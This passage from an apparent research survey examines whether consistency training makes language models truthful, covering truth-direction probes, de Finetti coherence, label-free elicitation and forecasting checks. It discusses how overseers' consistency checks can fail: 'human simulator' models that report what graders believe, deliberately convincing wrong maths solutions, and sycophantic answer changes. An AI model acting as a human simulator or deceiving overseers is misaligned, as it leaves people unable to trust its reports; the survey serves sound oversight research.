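Research on what happens inside models bears on the first three premises. As a model reads a statement, each of its layers represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers collect these lists for many statements and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the lists for true statements from those for false ones. If a probe measures how far each list lies along one line, researchers call that line a truth direction. A truth direction that worked for every wording would be a good candidate for the single estimate.

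Early probes failed at negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained on affirmative statements did not work on the same statements with "not" added. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate a model's internal activity for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

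A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two, so it learns roughly their sum, t_G + t_P. For negated statements, truth lies along t_G − t_P. How well the probe works on them depends on the product of the two,

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still scores true negated statements higher than false ones. If the two are equally long, it cannot distinguish true from false. If t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher.

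All three cases seem to occur within one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost completely reversed true and false on negated statements. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P, and the probes worked on negated statements. The model therefore seems to form an estimate of truth that accounts for "not" as it processes the sentence.

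Probes trained on affirmative statements work more reliably on negated ones when the model is more capable. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. Doing better than chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that failures on small models may understate what consistency training could do for larger ones.

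### From negation to other relations

Negation tests whether a model has one estimate per claim, while compound statements give some evidence about whether its estimates for different claims are consistent with each other. Bürger and colleagues learned t_G from affirmative and negated statements alone, and it also separated true from false conjunctions, disjunctions and German statements. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training data helped only slightly. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements worked on both kinds of compound statement in Llama-3.1-8B, though on three topics they did much better with "and" than with "or".

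The pattern weakens when tasks take more steps. Poulis and colleagues tested equations with up to three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Truth directions for these appeared in later layers than those for simple facts, and probes transferred much less well between tasks that needed several steps. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, though it helped probes generalize to simple factual tasks. It is therefore an idealization to assume that the model has a single estimate that stays the same across tasks.

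There is also some direct evidence that a model's answers depart from its internal estimates. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), two kinds of probe distinguished true from false statements as well after negation as before, but the probability the model gave to a statement being true became a worse guide. The paper's overall conclusion is less favourable, because rewording statements into less familiar text also made true and false ones harder to separate inside the model. Poulis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes disagreed with a model's answers and were often better calibrated when the model was uncertain.

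These results make the first three premises plausible for simple, settled facts. They provide less evidence about the claims on which models contradict themselves most, such as the mountain heights that Qwen2.5-7B had not learned well. A probe can separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" without giving a sensible estimate, such as 0.6, for a doubtful claim. However, Bao and colleagues found that probes were calibrated on some question-answering tasks, which suggests that the directions carry some information about degrees of confidence.

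The premise about repair has the least support, because none of these studies involved consistency training. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use when it answers, and Bürger and colleagues leave to future work experiments that change activity along these directions. An earlier result suggests the opposite of the premise. When Irpan and colleagues trained a model to give matching answers to two versions of a prompt, its internal activity for the two versions moved further apart.

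### Text by authors who disagree

The case against a general disposition to be consistent starts with pretraining, in which models learn to predict the next word of text written by many people. Dragonevskiy proves that the best possible predictor of such text can give conflicting answers to the same question, even if every author is perfectly consistent.

Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. Anna always says that a certain bridge is safe, and Ben always says that it is not. Anna writes formally 70% of the time and informally 30% of the time, and Ben does the reverse. Dragonevskiy measures how much style reveals about the author by the difference between these shares, which is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Anna wrote a formal passage is

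(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The best predictor therefore gives a probability of 0.7 to the bridge being called safe in formal text and 0.3 in informal text. If someone uses these as the model's probabilities that the bridge is safe, an opponent can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the bridge is safe for 30 cents in the informal style, and sell the same ticket for 70 cents in the formal style. The opponent gains 40 cents whether or not the bridge is safe. Dragonevskiy's experiments measure profit per ticket traded, which is 0.2 here, while the theorem gives the total of 0.4.

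Pretraining rewards this inconsistency. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would have an average loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, while the inconsistent predictor has a loss of about 0.611. More data and larger models would bring the answers closer to 0.7 and 0.3, so scale alone would not remove the inconsistency.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who wrote the text, but notes that a user's choice of style is not evidence about the bridge. The model needs to treat the two styles alike only when the developer wants the same answer in both, and next-word training contains no information about when that is. On this view, the mistake is using a predictor of authors as a source of beliefs, and a consistency term can add the missing requirement.

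The theorem is about a model's answers, so it does not rule out an internal estimate of whether the bridge is safe. A good predictor might have that estimate as well as a separate one of what the author will say. But the theorem does show that pretraining gives a model no general reason to report its own estimate of the bridge's safety. It also suggests another way a model could acquire a general disposition to be consistent. If consistency training taught the model to answer as Anna whatever the style of the question, its answers would be as consistent as hers on every subject she writes about. Imitating a real author would work less well, because people's probability judgments are often incoherent too.

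Conflicts between authors also cannot explain every violation. Within one style, the ideal predictor gives 0.7 to the bridge being safe and 0.3 to it not being safe, so it satisfies negation. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a median negation violation of 0.472 when Dragonevskiy asked yes-or-no questions in Russian, close to the maximum of 0.5. Dragonevskiy attributes failures within one format to limits in what models can represent. Training that fixed either these failures or the disagreement between formats would not necessarily fix the other.

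### Working out related answers together

A model could also give coherent answers without storing coherent beliefs, by working out related answers together when asked. Andrews and Sarkar found evidence of this in stock forecasts. Four ranges for the next day's return combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt instead of in separate sessions, the average violation fell from about 0.002 to nearly zero, and rounding could account for most of what remained.

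Asking about an event and its complement in one prompt reduced violations, but asking about two less closely related events together increased them, so putting several questions in one prompt was not enough by itself. Seeing the relation probably lets the model assign probabilities to the four ranges and add them up. This is how Model S works, except that the prompted model builds its probabilities while answering and discards them afterwards.

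Irrelevant remarks also affected the answers in the separate sessions. Some violations rose about tenfold when the prompt included a comment such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A firmly stored belief should be harder to shift. A suggested forecasting procedure also made the answers much less coherent, perhaps because its last step asked the model to apply its own judgment, which it may have done differently for each event.

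If joint computation is the main source of coherence, consistency training could teach a model to consider related questions before answering. That habit would transfer to any relation the model could recognize, so it would look like a disposition in most tests. But it would depend on the model having room to reason, and might disappear when the model had to answer immediately. Written reasoning cannot explain the improvements in Dragonevskiy's models, because their probabilities came from the first word of the answer.

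A model could reason coherently in each session and still give conflicting answers across sessions. Asked about two neighbouring ranges, it might estimate 0.40 and 0.38, which implies 0.78 for the two combined. Asked about the combined range in another session, it might estimate the two parts at 0.42 and 0.40 and answer 0.82. For joint computation to give consistent answers across sessions, the model must therefore start from the same estimates each time, which brings back part of the premise about a single estimate. Andrews and Sarkar tested these prompts on only one model and one kind of forecast, so it is unknown how far the result extends.

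### The case for consistency as a general objective

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency in general instead of fixing each fault separately. They describe every kind of consistency with one rule, which is that inputs related in a certain way must produce outputs related in a corresponding way. For example, two wordings of a question must get the same answer, while a claim and its negation must get opposite answers. Developers could then use the same methods for logic, sycophancy and self-description, changing only the relation.

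They acknowledge that enough varied data might make models consistent without such training, but argue that developers are running out of public text while the faults persist. The theorem about conflicting authors strengthens this argument, because more text of the same kind would not remove the fault it describes.

One objection to the proposal by Pres and colleagues is that it only shifts the difficulty to specifying the relations. They reply that recognizing an inconsistency is easier than producing consistent answers, so language models can find related questions and judge the results. That is often true, but the models that reported "no conflict" for almost every set of statements in *LogiConBench* would make poor judges, and training with them would not correct the violations they missed.

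Pres and colleagues warn that constraints could make models rigid where flexibility helps, but call this an open question. They note that building structure into models by hand has often worked less well than scaling them up, but answer that their constraints apply to a model's behaviour and do not restrict its design. They aim to remove particular inconsistencies that cause harm, rather than make models perfectly consistent.

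The hope for broad transfer rests on an analogy with instruction tuning. The analogy has a weakness because a model can read an instruction in its prompt, but a model asked in a fresh conversation whether Rex is a dog cannot see the earlier question about whether he is a poodle. To be consistent, it must either base both answers on the same estimate or think of the related question itself. Training on many relations could encourage either, but success at following new instructions does not show that it would.

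### Conditions that cover every relation

Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* offers a way to choose what to train, starting from theorems that give necessary and sufficient conditions for a standard of rationality. For probabilities, it uses de Finetti's theorem, by which probabilities are coherent if and only if no opponent can guarantee a profit by betting against them. A penalty based on that guaranteed profit would cover every logical relation among a set of claims, including relations nobody had listed. Transfer between relations would then no longer matter for those claims, though transfer to other claims still would.

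He applies the same approach to choices. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys two apples and three pears for $8, although three apples and two pears would have cost $7. The next day the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys three apples and two pears for $8, although the first basket would now have cost $7. The first choice implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite, so no stable preference in which more fruit is better explains both. A theorem by Sydney Afriat shows that if a set of choices contains no such cycles, including longer ones, then some such preference fits the choices. Another theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers choices that depend on both beliefs and preferences.

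A model that is consistent by one of these standards may be inconsistent elsewhere. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on tests of how consistent its spending choices were, yet a version of the same model readily changed its answers when users suggested wrong ones. The spending tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had little opportunity to contradict itself.

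As Andrews says, a model can satisfy all these conditions with terrible beliefs and goals, so developers still need other training signals. They also have to choose a standard of consistency. Expected-utility theory, for example, rules out a general preference for known odds over unknown ones, though some people consider that preference reasonable. A model could also violate none of the conditions on a million training sets and still contradict itself on the next.

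Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because answers in different roles need not agree. He would still penalize conflicting answers to different wordings of a question within the same role. The developer then has to decide whether a change of style is only a new wording or signals a new role, which the theorems cannot determine.

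## Whether overseers can rely on coherence

Overseers who cannot grade a model's answers would like to use consistency checks in place of an answer key. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. True beliefs are coherent, because facts never contradict one another.
2. False answers are hard to keep coherent across many relations.
3. A model that passes many varied checks is therefore probably truthful.
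4. Overseers can therefore use such checks to guide training where nobody can grade the answers.

The first step is sound, because a model that gave probability 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one would pass every check. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster can satisfy many kinds of check only if it has a consistent model of the world. That seems plausible, but the flat-Earth model described earlier also meets that requirement.

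### Where the errors come from

Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. An overseer asks whether a bridge is safe and, in a fresh conversation, whether it is unsafe. If the model's errors are independent, both answers are right in 64% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and they contradict each other in the remaining 32%. Of the consistent pairs, 94% (64 out of 68) are right, so passing the check is useful evidence that the answers are correct. If three such answers are consistent, the chance that they are right rises to 98.5%.

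Now suppose the model answers both questions from a single stored belief, which is false in 20% of cases. The two answers are always consistent but are right only 80% of the time, so the overseer learns nothing from the check about whether they are right.

False answers are therefore hard to keep coherent when they arise separately, but easy when they share a source. This matters for consistency training, which is meant to link answers that a model used to produce separately.

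### What a repair does to the error

One result in favour of the argument holds wherever the errors come from. Dragonevskiy proves a version of it that extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a repair moves a set of answers to the nearest probabilities that satisfy the conditions, then whatever the truth turns out to be,

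total error after ≤ total error before − sum of the squared changes.

The model gave a probability of 0.7 that the bridge would open before 2030 and 0.5 that it would not. The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4. Each answer moves by 0.1, so the total squared error must fall by at least 0.02. If the bridge opens in time, the total falls from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it does not, the total falls from 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

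The two answers can be plotted as a point on a plane, where the two possible truths are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the coherent answers lie on the straight line between them. Repair moves the point to the nearest place on that line. The shortest path meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the repaired point is closer than the original to both possible truths. Dragonevskiy's version also covers partial repairs, in which an overseer enforces only the conditions on small sets of claims.

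The guarantee applies to the total error, and the error on a single answer can still rise. If the bridge opens in time, the error on "it opens" rises from 0.09 to 0.16 and only the other answer improves, so someone who asks only whether it opens would be worse off.

Training also need not follow the shortest path. All three of the new pairs below satisfy negation perfectly:

| Answers | Total error if it opens | Total error if it does not |
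|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (original) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the pair 0.6 and 0.4 beats the original in both cases, because the first number has to lie between about 0.588 and 0.608 to do so. A penalty on violations is zero anywhere on the line, so the theorem does not guarantee that training with such a penalty will reduce the error.

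A lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct answers, either. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in another. The repair changes both to 0.4, which lowers the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72, but the model now rejects the claim in both formats instead of one. This is how Dragonevskiy's repairs could lower accuracy on pairs of formats, as reported earlier, without contradicting the theorem.

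The theorem also doesn't help when answers are coherent but wrong. The gain depends on how far the answers have to move to become coherent, and these answers don't have to move.

### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent models tend to make more accurate forecasts. They built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and compared each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. They used two sets of questions, one from prediction-market websites and one from news articles.

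The table gives the correlations for the betting measure. A value near 1 means forecasters with more violations also had larger errors, and a negative value means they had smaller ones.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 |
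| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities did best on both sets. They are among the three checks that a model fails if it answers 50% to everything, which may partly explain why. Negation, the check that researchers train on most often, was unreliable. On the news questions, an overseer who picked forecasters by their negation scores would have tended to pick the worse ones.

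These correlations come from a small selection of forecasters, which Paleka and colleagues say may not represent future models. The correlations may also arise because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. To gauge this, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and got 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined betting measure correlates only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores than MMLU does. Their second measure, based on simulated futures, has a stronger correlation, at 0.85 and 0.66. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions.

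A more basic limit is that nobody had trained these forecasters on the checks. A correlation found in such models can disappear once developers optimize one of the two quantities, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Paleka and colleagues raise this possibility because ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts more consistent without reliably making them more accurate.

### Reporting what a person would believe

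Suppose a model monitors a power station. It has inferred from vibration data that a pump has failed and that the pressure gauge is stuck at its normal reading. The engineers see only the gauge. The model could report its own estimates or what a careful engineer who trusts the gauge would believe.

| Claim | The model's own estimate | What the engineer would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has failed | 0.97 | 0.05 |
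| The pump has not failed | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| The cooling has stopped | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| The gauge is accurate | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Both columns satisfy negation and the implication from a failed pump to stopped cooling. More consistency checks would not help, because they compare answers only with one another, and each column's answers can all come from a single probability distribution.

The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, centres on this problem and calls a system of this kind a human simulator. Ordinary training favours human simulators to some degree, because a model that says what its graders believe gets the same reward as one that tells the truth when the graders are right, and more when they are mistaken.

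The second step of the argument assumes that falsehoods take effort to maintain. That is true of a liar who invents each answer separately, but a language model learns from text in which people express their beliefs, so it already has much of what it needs to predict what they believe. A simulation of an ordinary person would include that person's inconsistencies, which checks might detect and so reveal the simulation. Consistency training would remove those inconsistencies, leaving the checks without that evidence.

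### Searching a model for the truth

If a model's answers can mislead, its internal activity might still reveal what it knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for this called contrast-consistent search, which needs no correct answers and leaves the model's weights alone. It presents each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to turn the model's internal activity into a probability that the statement is true. The penalty is

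(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))².

For 0.7 and 0.5 this is 0.04, the square of the simple violation. A second term penalizes unconfident answers, which keeps the probe from giving 0.5 for every statement. The method uses a small-scale version of the argument from coherence, which is that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features of the model's activity are likely to satisfy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy these conditions. For example, a probe could track something as irrelevant as whether the question contains the letter z. It could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when there is a z, and the reverse when there isn't. The two outputs would always sum to 1 with complete confidence, so the penalty would be zero. In their experiments, the methods they tested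 found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity, which was not always the truth.

Checking more relations would rule out a probe that accepts claims containing the letter z and rejects the rest. If claim A has no z and claim B has one, the probe rejects A but accepts "A and B", which violates the condition for conjunction. But checking more relations would not rule out a probe that tracks the beliefs of a coherent character the model simulates. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods that use no labels will still have difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character.

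### Labels chosen for how well they fit together

A later method did much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims and search for the set of true-or-false labels that scores highest on

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then labels one claim at a time, resolving any contradictions and revising earlier labels. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has chosen.

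The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of training on supplied labels and with contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Labels found by the search | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

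The supplied labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgments for the third. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, and the method was right 79.7% of the time. These results count against the concern that label-free methods can only reproduce human beliefs, because the typical human belief is often wrong on two of the four tasks.

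These results are weaker evidence for logical consistency. Wen and colleagues used only simple rules, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right, and they credit most of the success to mutual predictability. Dropping the logical rules made results on the misconceptions only moderately worse. The rules were essential on the task of choosing replies, but mainly because without them the search nearly always gave every item the same label.

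An example in the paper shows how little logical consistency narrows the possible labels. Two claims compare lying with honesty, one calling lying more harmless and the other calling honesty more harmless. Two more compare writing correct code with cheating on the tests for it, again in both directions. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings remain. Mutual predictability favours the two that apply the same principle to both pairs, but one of these rates honesty and correct code as more harmless, while the other rates lying and cheating as more harmless. The choice between them depends on what the pretrained model already associates with the word "harmless".

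The method therefore works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues confirmed this with a task where the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods when something else was more prominent than the truth. The methods included a relative of the search, by Wen and colleagues, that takes less compute. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of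 tense by less than two.

In one test, the methods had to label whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct. Every method's labels, except those from one group of combined probes, matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. Another test mixed maths problems with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the political statements as on the maths.

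Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, or consistency conditions richer than those in contrast-consistent search, so their results don't show how a model trained on many relations would do. But political leaning can be as consistent as factual accuracy, so richer conditions would not necessarily have favoured accuracy.

### Whether pretraining rules out coherent falsehoods

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It uses "coherence" in a different sense, to mean how probable a whole set of answers is under a pretrained model. In one of its examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and some other sauce on burgers, and between ketchup and some other sauce on fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35%, and so is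 ketchup on fries. But only 17.5% of people choose both mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning from a limited number of labelled examples while favouring answers that are jointly probable. It shows that a starting model closer to the process that generates the true answers gives a better lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They caution that maximizing a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare theirs with alternatives. The theorem's extension to methods that use no labelled examples during the search is a conjecture.

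In reply to the objection about coherent falsehoods, Qiu and colleagues argue that a set of answers based on a conspiracy theory may be consistent with itself but gets a low score because it conflicts with most of what the model read in pretraining. This is a good reply for conspiracy theories, but it is less convincing for the engineer's belief about the pump, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and their shared mistakes would score well. The reply also relies on the pretrained model's knowledge rather than on coherence, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether that knowledge is enough to single out the truth.

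They also report a small test on deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to sets of about five related maths problems, as well as solutions it was told to make incorrect but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion weights, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each one alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more, so comparing solutions exposed the deception.

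Qiu and colleagues conclude that optimizing joint plausibility across many contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". The test does not support so strong a claim. GPT-5 was told to make convincing errors, but it was not told to make them agree with one another, as a human simulator's errors would. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal might not detect deception that arises naturally or through training.

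Qiu and colleagues' experiment on grade-school maths shows that too much optimization can undo some of the accuracy gained. A model with one billion weights repeatedly revised its answers to 100 problems based on its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the average of each run's best round was 45.9%. Picking the best round after the fact exaggerates the drop, since some of those peaks were luck. They suggest stopping when accuracy begins to decline, but an overseer who cannot grade the answers would not know when to stop.

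### How training changes what a check is worth

A coherence check is useful to the extent that truthful models pass it more often than untruthful ones. Training a model to be consistent can change this difference, and the effect depends on how far the consistency transfers to other logical relations.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 models are truthful, 45 are confused, and five are coherently false. An overseer has ten checks for training and ten held-out checks. Truthful and coherently false models pass every check, while a confused model passes each one half the time, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a given set of ten. Ten checks would therefore usually rule out all the confused models but none of the coherently false ones, although real checks are rarely this independent.

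| Situation | Truthful | Confused | Coherently false | Truthful among those that pass the trained checks | Truthful among those that pass the held-out checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 45 | 5 | 91% | 91% |
| After training, pattern-specific learning | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 91% |
| After training, full coherence disposition | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

If training teaches consistency only on the trained patterns, every model passes the checks on those patterns, so passing them is not evidence that a model is truthful. Held-out checks are still useful because confused models remain confused outside the trained patterns.

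With a full disposition, no confused models remain. The last row assumes that 30 of them became truthful and 15 became coherently false. That raises the number of truthful models from 50 to 80, but an overseer has less reason to trust a model that passes, because the held-out checks no longer distinguish between models. For a pass to be as strong evidence of truthfulness as it was before training, at least 41 of the 45 confused models would have to become truthful.

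The outcome therefore depends on which coherent set of answers the model ends up with as training removes its contradictions. The work on label-free methods suggests that it will be the most prominent one. Those answers are probably true for elementary facts, but they may not be for questions that most people get wrong or on which the model has mainly learned what people say.

A failed consistency check reveals an error however the model was trained, so an overseer can keep using checks to detect errors. But once a model has been successfully trained to be consistent, passing the checks is weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

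### Precautions and their costs

If developers keep some independent relations out of training, overseers have a test that the model can still fail. Relations derived from the trained ones are unsuitable, because training would improve the model's consistency on them anyway. COND is a good candidate to hold out because its violations closely tracked forecasting errors. CONDCOND follows from COND, so a developer who holds out COND has to hold out CONDCOND too.

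Reserving relations for checks may leave the model inconsistent about conditional probabilities, which many decisions depend on. It also conflicts with Calanzone and colleagues' advice to train on all the constraints together when in doubt. Reserved checks become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who compares twenty training runs on them and keeps the best has begun to optimize for them, if only slowly. If training produces a full disposition, reserving relations does not help.

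Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversary to search for checks the model is likely to fail, which would make it harder for the model to learn only a fixed list of patterns. Dragonevskiy's learned opponent shows that this can work on a small scale but can also make training less stable. Models trained against it answered 73.5% of the questions that required a transitive inference, compared with 91.4% for models trained with the exact penalty in the main experiment.

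An adversary also needs a way to identify which claims are related. Dragonevskiy's training procedure could distinguish genuine pairs from decoys because it had generated both. In ordinary text, a person or another model has to judge whether one claim implies another, and an adversary rewarded for finding violations would gain from every mistaken judgment. Even a perfect adversary would find no violations in the engineer's column of the pump table.

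Truth anchors address that weakness. They matter most when the starting model already has faults, since consistency training can entrench them. But choosing the facts is difficult. A human simulator's answers already match everything its overseers know, so anchoring it to that knowledge would not change them. Useful anchors are facts that the simulated person would get wrong. At the power station, someone could open the pump on randomly chosen days and score the model's earlier reports against what they find.

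*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies a similar idea to probes. It describes datasets in which the truth conflicts with what is likely, with what a role-played character believes, or with what the instructions ask for. A probe that does well on ordinary facts but badly on these datasets has probably learned to detect something other than truth.

Verified answers are expensive and scarcest on the subjects where overseers need them most. Developers could use verified answers to easy questions and hope that the effect carries over to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried combining the penalty from contrast-consistent search with labelled examples from an easy task. This sometimes did better than other methods but did not solve the problems reliably.

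Finally, developers can report accuracy beside coherence, with separate figures for questions on which common belief is wrong. Forecasts can't be scored for accuracy until the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, which researchers can later use to see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Past events give quicker results, but the model's training data may include them. Some questions will never have a known outcome, so overseers can only extrapolate from subjects where they can check the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's failure on such questions could go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.
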